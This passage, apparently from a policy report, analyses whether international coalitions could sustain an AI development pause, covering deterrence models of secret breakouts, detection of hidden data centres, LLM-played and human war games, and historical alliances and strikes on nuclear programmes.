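### What it costs to deter a breakout

Gan then asks when both countries would keep to a mutual pause. The table shows the payoffs in the main example, which are the same for both countries.

| What happens | Payoff to one country |
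|---|---|
| It advances in secret and the rival doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps pausing while the rival advances | 0.6 |

These figures come from illustrative values. Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and the two countries split control equally if both pause or both race. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. A successful breakout is therefore worth an 80% chance of survival and full control, which together are valued at 5, minus 0.8 for development, or 3.2.

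Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries race. Let m be the average number of findings per month that monitors would make about a secret project, and w the response window in months. Monitors catch a cheater in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). If they do, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. Pausing is at least as good as cheating when

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) ≈ 0.383

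With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. At that rate, monitors would catch only 32% of breakouts in time. That is enough to deter a country that weighs the odds, because it gains 0.7 if it cheats successfully and loses 1.5 if it is caught.

Each country also has to prefer a mutual pause with monitoring to a race. In the example, a mutual pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, but monitoring subtracts 27 × m from that gain, so neither will accept an m above 0.056 findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or about 6.9 months. Even then, a race is also an equilibrium.

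Monitoring offers weak protection against a leader that cheats anyway. At the highest level of monitoring that either country would pay for, monitors would catch 49% of breakouts within 12 months. Catching 90% in that time would take an average of 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate at that level. To get that much protection, a coalition would need much cheaper monitoring or a leader that valued the pause much more.

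### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Chips keep accumulating while both countries pause. Gan assumes compute doubles every six months, which doubles research speed every year. The gap in capability stays the same, but a secret project that starts a year into the pause does research twice as fast. A year of chip growth therefore shortens the window about as much as a merger of four equal followers. Gan's fuller model, in which research also speeds up during the breakout, gives 8.6 months instead of 8.2.

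| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, the burden of deterring a breakout outweighs the value of the pause to either country.

Cheaper monitoring or a safer pause would make the agreement last longer. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause would remain for a new breakout to succeed. If monitoring cost twice as much, no agreement could start. Gan also considers a verified commitment by the follower to match the leader's safety research. Using a simulated reduction in risk, Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe during the pause from 10% to 6.8%, which extends the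 agreement to month 25.5.

Limiting chips would also help, because growing compute shortens the window in this model. If compute doubled every three months, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. Epoch AI found that the computing power of chips sold doubles every nine months, which suggests that the window would shrink more slowly than in Gan's main example. If an agreement stopped the chip stock from growing, the window would stop shrinking.

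The extra months could be valuable. In Gan's simulations, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month mutual pause with continued safety research lowers that to 27%, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7%. But this assumes that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other's project. If the second country continues its project to completion, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79%.

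The dates also depend on how dangerous governments think a race is. When Gan puts the simulated risks into the game, a race is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement holds from then until month 10.4. If a race carries a 28% risk instead, the agreement fails almost immediately, because avoiding the race is worth less. The 18.9-month figure is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. Even the most favourable of these dates is well short of the five-year pause in Plan A, a US–China scenario by the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test case.

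### The window for stopping the leader

Gan derives the follower's window from the time the follower needs to reach the leader's level, but assumes that the leader's window is 12 months throughout the pause. The main results therefore show how long the leader can count on catching a cheating follower in time. A coalition that wants to stop the leader instead needs to know how long a cheating leader takes to become unstoppable.

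That depends on how far the leader still has to go, for instance to reach a threshold like Langley's. Suppose a breakout is decisive once the leader has made as much progress as it would in Δ months at full speed, starting from the level at which it paused. After d months of pause, it needs

(12 / ln 2) × ln(1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) × 2^(−d/12)) months

If Δ is 12, the leader needs 12 months to cross the threshold at the start of the pause, 7.0 after a year and 3.9 after two years. Its window is shorter than the follower's, and the agreement lasts until month 12.4 instead of 18.9. The next table gives results from the same formula for other distances.

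| Full-speed progress needed (Δ) | Leader's window at the start | Leader's window after 12 months | Agreement holds until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | never starts |
| 9 months | 9.0 months | 5.1 months | month 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.0 months | 7.0 months | month 12.4 |
| 18 months | 18.0 months | 11.2 months | month 18.9, when the follower's window becomes too short |

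Under the formula, if Δ is 12, halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement from month 12.4 to about month 26, while matched safety research would extend it to about month 17.

The coalition therefore has to stop the leader early. In Gan's scenario, a leader at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress accelerates, and the second half of this capability scale takes only about three months. A leader that paused halfway could therefore finish in secret in less than half the 6.9 months needed. If a breakout becomes decisive when the leader finishes the scale, and the payoffs stay the same, the pause has to begin within the first 11 months, when the leader has covered only about a quarter of the scale.

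A weak coalition also lacks a believable response. In Gan's game, countries respond to cheating by racing again. With the payoffs above, a country prefers this to waiting only if it expects to get more than a third of the control from the race. If control were proportional to compute, all countries other than the United States would together get about 28% of it, so they would rather wait, and the leader would know this. They would need a response that doesn't depend on outracing the leader, such as sabotage or a chip embargo. An embargo takes time to work, so they would have to detect the cheating early enough for it to take effect before the leader crosses the threshold.

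A strong leader also makes the follower more likely to cheat. If the leader expects 60% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from a pause, and the agreement lasts only until month 2.9, even with the leader's window fixed at 12 months.

### Capabilities hidden until release

Companies can develop a system long before the public sees it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how this affects an agreement between two firms to slow down.

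Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g below 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm's capability is ahead of safety research, and it would end both firms' profits. Pacing means developing at speed g, so capability never gets ahead of safety. Let v be the rate at which full-speed development raises a firm's own profit, z the rate at which it lowers the rival's, and h the rate of disaster while capability is ahead of safety. If h is constant, there are three cases.

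- If h is below (1 − g)(v − z), the firms cannot sustain pacing.
- If h is between (1 − g)(v − z) and (1 − g)v, they can sustain it only if they discover cheating quickly enough.
- If h is at least (1 − g)v, they can sustain it however long capabilities stay hidden.

If capabilities stay hidden for a time L, a developer that cheats can run at full speed for that long while its rival continues at a fraction g of that speed. This gives the cheater a lead of L(1 − g), which the rival can never close if both then race. In the middle case, pacing holds only up to some maximum delay.

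Suppose full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by 30% a year and lowers its rival's by 25%. Suppose also that safety advances half as fast and that the firms discount future profits at 10% a year. Pacing is then impossible if the disaster rate is below 2.5% a year and always possible at 15% or more. At 3%, it holds if capabilities stay hidden for no more than about six months. At 5%, the limit is about two and a half years. Firms that see little danger therefore need to discover cheating much sooner than firms that see a lot.

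Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies, like those Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, could shorten the delay. But it is an equilibrium for both firms to race whatever the delay, so evaluators alone would not make the companies slow down.

Faster detection can also discourage firms from stopping early. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that cannot restart development once they stop, and that learn of each other's stop after a random delay. If the delay is too long, both may race until disaster strikes. A shorter delay rules out that outcome but gives each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop first. When the firms trust each other only moderately, faster monitoring can therefore prevent an early stop, unless it is fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

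These results on delay are for two firms. If firms can see immediately when another stops, the argument for stopping extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it and have reason to follow. A coalition with many developers would therefore benefit from telling all of them at once when one stops.

### What monitors could see in 2026

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, Existential Risk Observatory, 2026) estimates that monitors are likely to miss data centres smaller than about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size usually has cooling towers or large chiller plants that look out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every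 data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones.

Epoch AI's survey of large data centres located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, but Epoch has traced the owners of 15.7 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though intelligence agencies may see more than public researchers can.

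How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit it would break. If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 of them could exceed the limit of 10²⁴ operations proposed by Scher and colleagues in about three days. They would need a month to reach 10²⁵, the limit in another proposal, and about eight years to reach 10²⁷, the limit in two others. A low limit is easy to break before anyone notices, but a cheater who has just broken it is probably further from the capability threshold, so the coalition would have longer to respond.

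Power use can also reveal a large cluster of chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. That much power would be hard to hide on a public grid, but the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce as much, so a determined state might generate it in secret. Scher and Thiergart also consider spies, whistleblowers and interviews highly feasible within a year.

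Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that whistleblowers and records of each chip's movements can work even if a developer splits a project among many small sites. They also suggest using the records of companies that supply data-centre equipment, and checking building designs for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

Several weak detection methods can together meet the requirement in Gan's game if they work independently. For example, if whistleblowers and power records would each expose a secret project once every five years on average, the combined rate would be 0.033 detections a month. That is just enough at the start of the pause, but by month 18 the coalition would need 0.054. No one seems to have estimated the real rates.

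If the United States is the leader, it could break out inside one of the enormous data centres it already has in plain sight, so hidden ones may be the smaller problem. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it, or how much. Inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording computations and repeating a random sample of them on other machines, partly to distinguish training from the ordinary use of a finished model. Until the leader accepts checks like these, outsiders could miss a breakout even at a data centre they are watching.

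### How joint decisions use up the window

After a finding, the coalition's members have to agree that it is real and decide what to do. Each month they take to do this leaves them one month less to stop the breakout. In Gan's main example, a one-month delay in responding ends the agreement at month 14.8 instead of month 18.9, and a two-month delay ends it at month 10.9. Each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months because the window for stopping a breakout shrinks by only about a quarter of a month each month.

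Scher and colleagues argue that their agreement can adapt fastest if few parties have to approve changes, which is one reason they start with a council of two. Nobody seems to have measured how coalition size would affect the response to an AI breakout, so the next table uses illustrative assumptions. Each member decides independently, after a wait that follows an exponential distribution with an average of one month. A breakout by the leader is decisive after the equivalent of 12 months at full speed, so with no delay the agreement would last until month 12.4. The calculation treats the average wait as a fixed delay.

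| Members | Average wait if all must agree | Agreement holds until | Average wait for a majority | Agreement holds until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 months | month 9.5 | 1.0 months | month 9.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 months | month 8.2 | 1.5 months | month 8.2 |
| 5 | 2.3 months | month 6.2 | 0.8 months | month 10.1 |
| 10 | 2.9 months | month 4.7 | 0.8 months | month 9.9 |
| 20 | 3.6 months | month 3.2 | 0.8 months | month 10.1 |

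Under unanimity, the coalition must wait for its slowest member, so a larger coalition is likely to take longer to respond. Under majority rule, it can act without its slowest members, so growing from five members to twenty makes almost no difference to the wait. If any two of five members could trigger a response, the average wait would be about two weeks. The worst arrangement is for each member to wait for the one before it. Five members would then take five months on average, and the agreement could barely start.

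A voting rule cannot speed up a response that depends on a particular state. If the response is an embargo and Taiwan makes the chips, the coalition has to wait for Taiwan no matter how the other members vote. Such states could shorten the wait by passing the necessary laws before the pause begins, so that shipments stop once a finding is confirmed, without a new decision.

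## What simulations and war games have found

The formulas for growth, deterrence and detection all depend on values that nobody has measured. Researchers can test how much those values matter by running a model thousands of times and varying them. They can also stage a crisis with AI systems or people in the roles, to see what players do when no formula determines their choices. AI systems can replay a crisis thousands of times, but the results mainly show how AI systems behave. Games with people take hours each, so there are few to learn from, though the players may try moves that the designers never considered.

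### How often a follower catches up

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulated competition between two economies once AGI can fully replace human labour, to find when the leader's head start fades and when it grows into lasting dominance. The model tracks the gaps between leader and follower in AI quality, AI adoption and amount of hardware, as well as in capital if investment responds slowly. Together these gaps determine the gap in income per person.

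When hardware is plentiful, the outcome depends on the technology gap, X, and the deployment gap, Z. Both are logarithms, so a gap doubles when a twofold lead becomes fourfold. Once the head start is over, they change as follows:

dX/dt = bZ − pX

dZ/dt = rX − qZ

Here b measures how much the leader's wider use of AI improves its technology, and r how much its better technology widens its use. The rates at which the two gaps close by themselves, for instance because the follower copies the leader, are p and q. If both are positive, the lead fades when

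b × r < p × q

Suppose p and q are both 0.2. If b and r are 0.1, a fourfold lead in both technology and deployment shrinks to twofold in about seven years. If b and r are 0.9, a twofold lead becomes fourfold within a year.

The rate p can also be negative, in which case the technology gap widens by itself because the leader's AI helps build better AI faster than the follower can copy it. A hardware shortage slows the leader at first, but it can later protect the lead if the leader spends its higher income on hardware that the follower can't afford.

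Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, and drew most values at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3 to 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly.

| Head start | Lead fades, fast investment | Lead fades, slow investment | 100-fold income gap, fast investment | 100-fold income gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
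| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start makes an extreme gap more likely but hardly affects whether the lead fades. A 100-fold gap after 20 years means the leader's income grew about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's.

The finding that only about a fifth of leads fade depends heavily on the range chosen for p. Sytsma drew p evenly from −0.5 to 0.3, so about 62% of the draws were negative, and each of those runs had to diverge. In the other roughly 1,500 runs, the lead faded more than half the time. Only 82 of them, or about 5%, reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 1,942 of the roughly 2,500 runs with a negative p.

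The lower limit of −0.5 is mostly a judgement. It combines a published estimate of how much automated research could speed up software progress with an assumption that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. If only an eighth stayed with the leader, the limit would be about −0.26, and fewer than half of the draws would be negative. These simulations therefore can't establish how likely a follower is to catch up, but they do show that the likelihood depends mostly on whether AI progress speeds up further AI progress, as it did in Langley's simulations.

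### When the follower tries to stop the leader

For the runs that ended with a 100-fold gap, Sytsma also tested two policies the follower could adopt once the leader's income reached five times its own. One was a broad embargo on computing hardware, supply chains and infrastructure. The other kept the leader's AI out of allied and third-country markets. The table shows how often each policy kept the gap below 100-fold until year 20.

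| Policy | Strength | If the leader's AI progress feeds on itself | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad embargo | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Broad embargo | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Broad embargo | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Market restrictions | Strong | 1% | 19% |

The strong embargo raises p by 0.06, which is enough to turn a slightly negative p positive but makes little difference when p is −0.3 or −0.5. The embargo strengths are assumptions too, so a real embargo could be more severe. The simulated embargo also does not hurt the follower or provoke retaliation, so the simulation makes it look better than it would be. The 93% figure comes from only about 80 runs.

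In the model, when progress speeds up further progress, a strong embargo that starts soon after the gap opens prevents a 100-fold gap about 25% of the time, twice as often as one that starts at a fivefold gap. But a coalition that has to negotiate first may easily miss the early period, and the model leaves out negotiation because it treats the follower as one bloc. It also can't show what extra members would add, because it compares income per person, so another equally rich member would leave the gap unchanged.

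Both economies in this model already have AGI when the simulation starts, so the follower cannot prevent the leader from reaching it. The follower can at best return to parity, because none of the feedbacks can push the leader's advantage below zero. Sytsma also assumes that both sides keep control of their AI, so the results are relevant to a coalition that fears domination but not to one that fears an uncontrolled system.

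### An alliance against its own strongest member

A coalition against the leader may include states that rely on the leader for protection. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, studied a similar problem in the American campaign to acquire Greenland from Denmark. They asked when NATO's members would enforce the rule against coercing an ally if the United States broke it.

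In their model, a member enforces the rule if enough others do. Suppose n others enforce it. Joining them is at least as good as staying out when

B + R − K/(n + 1) ≥ W − S × n/N

Here B is the value the member places on upholding the rule, and R is the value of having helped a threatened ally. K is the total burden of enforcement, which the enforcing members split equally. W is the benefit of staying on good terms with the leader, and N is the number of members. S is the shame of staying out, which grows with the proportion of members that enforce.

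In an alliance of ten with B at 3, R at 1, K at 6, W at 4 and S at 2, a member that acts alone gets −2, compared with 4 for staying out. If five others join, both choices are worth 3, so five is the tipping point. If the leader raises W from 4 to 5, a member joins only if all nine others do. A modest bribe or threat can therefore mean that a coalition needs all of the members instead of just over half. Adl and Williams also give a simplified formula for the tipping point, but its estimate can be far too low. It gives about five in the first case, but only about six in the second, where a member needs all nine others to join.

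The model also assumes that a member gets B only if it helps enforce the rule, which removes much of the free-riding that makes a threshold public good hard to provide. If members that stay out also benefit, no coalition would form in the first example, because even when all nine others enforce the rule, staying out is worth 5.2 and joining only 3.4. Preventing an AI disaster would protect everyone, so the version with free-riding is probably closer to the AI case.

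### Whether the tipping point appeared

Adl and Williams tested the theory by having language models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. They used Mistral Large 3 from Europe; DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 from China; and Grok 4.2, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 from the United States. In each of five rounds, every player chose one of eight actions, such as making an offer, applying economic pressure, appealing to an international institution or conceding. The study reports 3,604 completed games.

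These games were poorly suited to revealing a tipping point. Of the allies facing the United States, only Denmark and Canada had their own players, and one other player represented NATO as an institution. The researchers also didn't systematically vary how many allies were committed to enforcing the rule. A test would need separate players for many more allies. Researchers could then commit some of them to enforcement and see whether the rest joined suddenly once a certain number had joined.

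Adl and Williams instead compared games in which Russia was told to act as a spoiler with games in which it wasn't. They predicted that a spoiler would weaken the coalition and increase escalation (threats, economic pressure, aggressive statements and moves to leave the alliance). The opposite happened. Escalation made up 16.1% of actions with the spoiler and 22.2% without it. Adl and Williams suggest that an obvious spoiler may have united the other players around restraint. That is possible, but Russia isn't a NATO member, so changing its instructions doesn't change how many allies are available to enforce the rule.

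Simulated games that opened with military threats tended to escalate further, while those that opened with offers tended to stay cooperative. This fits an assurance game, in which early moves shape what players expect of each other. The same pattern would also appear if some models were more aggressive than others in every round.

A more basic problem is that many of the games did not use a language model. Adl and Williams classify only 2,185 of their 3,615 game files, which include some reruns, as real calls to a language model. Another 1,160 came from a stand-in program, and 270 are uncertain. They therefore base their main conclusions on the English games, where most of the calls were real. But the English sample's 77,137 actions match the total for all 2,572 English games after a few exclusions, so the sample appears to include 317 games from the stand-in program and 70 uncertain ones.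 If those 387 games were spread evenly across the conditions, they could in principle account for the whole difference between the spoiler and no-spoiler games.

The same problem affects the finding that the United States sometimes obtained concessions without coercion. This happened in 58 games, 49 of which used Danish or Chinese prompts. No game in either language was confirmed to have called a real model.

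The rules of the simulation don't specify how many players it takes to stop the United States, so a coalition can resist it but never formally block it. Successful resistance would be closest to prevention, because Greenland would stay as it was and no ally would take it instead.

### How much depends on the model and the wording

The English games give strong evidence that the prompt's wording affects escalation. Escalation made up 10.7% of actions with neutral instructions, 10.9% when the prompt stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future, and 28.6% when it presented an American acquisition as a real possibility. If the doubtful games were spread evenly, there are too few of them to explain the increase to 28.6%. All eight models escalated more under the acquisition prompt, though the increase was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.7 than for Kimi K2.6.

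*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 two-player scenarios based on AI risks, including prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts. In 39% of cases on average, the models failed to choose the action with the best combined outcome for both players. The paper lists the prompt's framing and the order of its information among the biases behind these failures.

In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verified limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose faster deployment. Across all the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude cooperated 98% of the time and Grok 2%. A researcher who simulated an arms race with only one of these models could conclude that restraint is nearly certain or nearly impossible, depending on the model.

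A stag hunt more closely resembles a coalition whose members would each join if they trusted the others. The table below shows what would happen if five copies of a model made the same choice independently, calculated from how often the model cooperated in the two-player stag hunts.

| Model | Cooperates in a stag hunt | All five cooperate | At least three of five cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 44% | 97% |
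| Claude 4.5 Opus | 70% | 17% | 84% |
| Average of the 15 models | 57% | 6% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 0.3% | 18% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 0.03% | 6% |

Real coalition members would talk to each other first, and a model might behave differently with four partners than with one. Still, the table shows that the choice of model could easily decide whether a simulated coalition forms. Researchers who use language models should repeat the game with several models and wordings, and trust only results that hold across them.

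The models seldom seemed to treat the games as tests. A check of ten models' written reasoning found signs of this in 0.34% of cases on average, although a model could suspect a test without writing it down. Cobben and colleagues also found that changing the rules of the game could improve outcomes by up to 31%, and that adding a mediator worked best. This modestly supports giving an AI agreement a neutral body to mediate between its members.

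No coalition can form in these scenarios because there are only two players. When both choose restraint, as in the weapons scenario, the result is prevention by agreement.

### What people do in an AI race

*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop game about a race to radically transformative AI, in which players act as the United States, China and large technology companies such as Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total.

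Blocs typically formed along national lines, with American companies siding with Washington and Chinese companies with Beijing. The races often ended with the losing bloc using military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Cooperation was difficult and usually happened only when governments imposed it, by nationalising companies in China or through public-private partnerships in the United States. Even when players had agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to trust one another, and deception was common.

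An independent specialist collected these findings in a structured way from the recollections of the game's three lead facilitators. "Often" and "typically" therefore describe the facilitators' impressions rather than measured frequencies. Even exact counts would leave a lot of uncertainty: if the losing side had used force in half of the 43 games, the true rate under the same rules could plausibly be from 35% to 65%.

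The game can't show how likely a race is, because its designers built a race into it. They also meant it to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risks, and that aim may encourage players to expect a dangerous ending. The game is more useful for showing what players try once they are in a race.

The losing side often attacked when the winner was about to deploy its AI. Players who wait that long have few options left short of war. Deterrence under MAIM relies on threats and limited sabotage much earlier, while the project is still under way. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that running the games made them considerably more worried about a direct military conflict over AI.

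The games also suggest that leads are hard to keep. The theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events, and several teams often reached radically transformative AI at the same time. In *Racing to the Precipice*, rivals who can see each other's progress cut more corners on safety when the gap between them is narrow. Frequent theft could narrow that gap and make a race more dangerous, even as it stops any one side from dominating.

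Players sometimes used force over Taiwan before the final stage of a game, which could disrupt the supply of chips. These disruptions slowed AI progress without stopping it and made relations between the players less stable. An embargo would probably have similar effects. Government policy in the games tended to be slow and reactive, and American elections could undo a strategy that had taken years to build. Both would leave a coalition less time to use a delay.

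Of these studies, *Intelligence Rising* gives players the most realistic means of blocking a leader, since they can attack, steal, negotiate or cut off supplies. But the only states in the game are the United States and China, so a coalition can be either one superpower and its companies or an agreement between the two superpowers. It can't be a group of middle powers. Attacking the leader's project prevents the threshold from being crossed only if the attacker also gives up its own project. Otherwise, the attacker probably takes the leader's place.

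Over the four years, the facilitators grew more willing to accept China winning the race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They now think a good outcome depends on guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. Such a guarantee would give the losing side less reason to attack, but only if it were in place before either side was close to winning.

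## What history shows about coalitions against a rising power

Governments that faced a would-be conqueror, or a rival close to its first nuclear weapon, had far more at stake than players in a war game. Past alliances show when weaker states have combined against the strongest, and past nuclear programmes show how much time a coalition can gain by stopping a single dangerous project.

### When great powers allied against the strongest

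Balance-of-power theory predicts that if one state threatens to dominate the rest, the other leading states will combine against it before it succeeds. The political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson tested this on great-power alliances in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007). They report that the great powers systematically opposed any land power that came close to dominating Europe, but did not systematically oppose a leading land power that was further from dominance.

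A coalition that followed this pattern against an AI leader would form late, when the leader was already near the threshold. European states could form coalitions late and still win because they could try again after a defeat. France fought off five coalitions between 1792 and 1809 before a sixth defeated it in 1814. A coalition that fails to stop an AI leader from crossing the threshold may not get a second attempt.

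Leading sea powers met much less resistance. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, studied coalitions over the last five centuries and found that a higher concentration of power in the global maritime system led to fewer and smaller coalitions against the leader. States allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger groups. Levy and Thompson argue that this was because sea powers wanted access to markets more than the territory of other great powers. They therefore don't find it puzzling that no coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War.

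Models in which each actor looks only at the others' strength imply that a stronger sea power should have faced more opposition, but it did not. States seem to have cared at least as much about what they expected the leader to do with its strength.

An AI leader that sells its models abroad looks more like a sea power than a land power. Other states profit from the trade and have little immediate reason to fear for their territory, so they may prefer to stay on good terms with it. But a leader with a decisive strategic advantage could threaten everyone's independence. If states judge the leader by its behavior before it crosses the threshold, they may keep trading with it until it is too late to oppose it.

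### Why coalitions often failed outside Europe

Europe may be a misleading guide. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight studies of other state systems, including the ancient Middle East, Greece and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. In these cases, one power usually came to dominate.

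In ancient China, for example, the state of Qin had six main rivals, which repeatedly allied against it. Qin broke up their alliances by making separate deals with individual members. It conquered the last of the six in 221 BCE and then ruled them all as a single empire.

Kaufman and colleagues draw several explanations for such failures from existing theories. States may leave the fighting to others, as in a threshold public good, and distant states are most tempted to leave it to the leader's neighbours. Some states join the leader for a share of the spoils, or because they expect to lose. The leader can encourage states to stand aside or join it by offering them better terms individually. It can also bribe a state's officials or set its factions against each other. Thucydides' history of the war between Athens and Sparta repeatedly describes cities that fell through treachery.

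Uncertainty makes these problems worse. Several powers may be seeking dominance at once, and weakening one can help another succeed. A state may reasonably help a strong but distant power against a weaker neighbor, then find that it has removed the distant power's most dangerous rival. This resembles displacement, but it can happen without anyone in the coalition planning it.

A coalition can also fail because its members don't strengthen themselves in time. They could copy the rising power's army or administration, but such reforms usually hurt powerful people at home, who resist them. An AI coalition would face similar resistance if it had to take chips from profitable businesses, or electricity from other users, to build up a joint project.

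Domination by one state also becomes more likely when an empire can turn captured land and people into more soldiers and taxes, because each victory then makes it stronger. A high resource exponent α has much the same effect in Langley's growth model. Historians have not estimated α for ancient empires, but the comparison suggests that a coalition should worry most when the leading developer can quickly turn revenue into chips and chips into more revenue.

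The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Levy and Thompson limit their claim to Europe and perhaps a few other self-contained continental systems. Europe also had states at its edges, Russia and later the United States, that entered the contest and restored the balance when a central power grew too strong. AI has no such outside states, because every country that could build a large computing cluster is already in the contest. New companies might restore the balance instead, but each would be another developer that could cross the threshold.

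Kaufman and colleagues also count a system as dominated when one state controls most of it. Rome is their model of an empire that dominated a whole system, yet Parthia and the larger German tribes remained outside its control. A coalition that fears domination might accept an outcome in which only some members keep their independence, but a coalition that fears an uncontrolled AI could not.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

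A nuclear programme resembles a dangerous AI project more closely than an invading army does, because other states have to act before the weapon exists. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when a state attacked nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. The table below compares four of these cases with the two main attempts to stop Iran after 2012.

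| Target | Who acted, and how | Delay gained | Target's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1942–44 | British commandos, Allied bombers and saboteurs attacked heavy-water production in occupied Norway | A few months from the bombing of November 1943 | Tried to ship the heavy water out, but saboteurs sank the ferry |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed a reactor | Disputed | Developed uranium enrichment |
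| North Korea, 1994 | The United States considered force, then offered reactors for electricity | 12 years until the first nuclear test | Agreed to stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but later left |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed a reactor after the United States declined to | The reactor never operated | Bulldozed the site |
| Iran, 2015 | Six powers used sanctions, then an agreement | Time needed to enrich uranium for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year | Kept to the main limits until after the United States withdrew |
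| Iran, 2025 | Israel bombed nuclear sites, and the United States joined in | Official American estimates ran from a few months to two years | Suspended cooperation with inspectors |

Israel's strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 succeeded partly because of their timing. Each country's nuclear programme still depended on one main facility, and neither country was about to build a weapon. Fuhrmann warned in 2012 that Iran was a harder target because an attacker would probably have to destroy six sites. If an attack has an 80% chance of destroying each site, and the chances are independent, it has only a 26% chance of destroying all six.

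A coalition that strikes early is more likely to succeed because the target has had less time to build more sites, but the evidence of danger is also weakest then. AI developers can already divide their work among several data centres, so a coalition may have only a short period in which one strike would stop a project.

#### Who was willing to attack

Fuhrmann describes five peacetime attempts to recruit a partner for an attack on nuclear facilities, none of which led to a joint attack. Israel approached Iran in 1977 about attacking Iraq's nuclear sites, and the Soviet Union asked the United States in the same decade to help attack a South African plant. In the 1980s, Indian leaders sought a joint operation with Israel against Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, and Libya asked Iraq and the Soviet Union to help it strike Israel's Dimona plant. Israel asked the United States to bomb the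 Syrian reactor in 2007.

Joint attacks were easier to arrange between states that were already working together. The Allies attacked the Norwegian plant during World War II, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after years of enforcing inspections there. In 2025, the United States joined Israel's campaign against Iran nine days after it began. An AI coalition that waited for a crisis before looking for partners would probably have to rely on whichever member was willing to act alone.

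*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) covers all the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack if they believed the target might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Their results cast doubt on the common view that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers.

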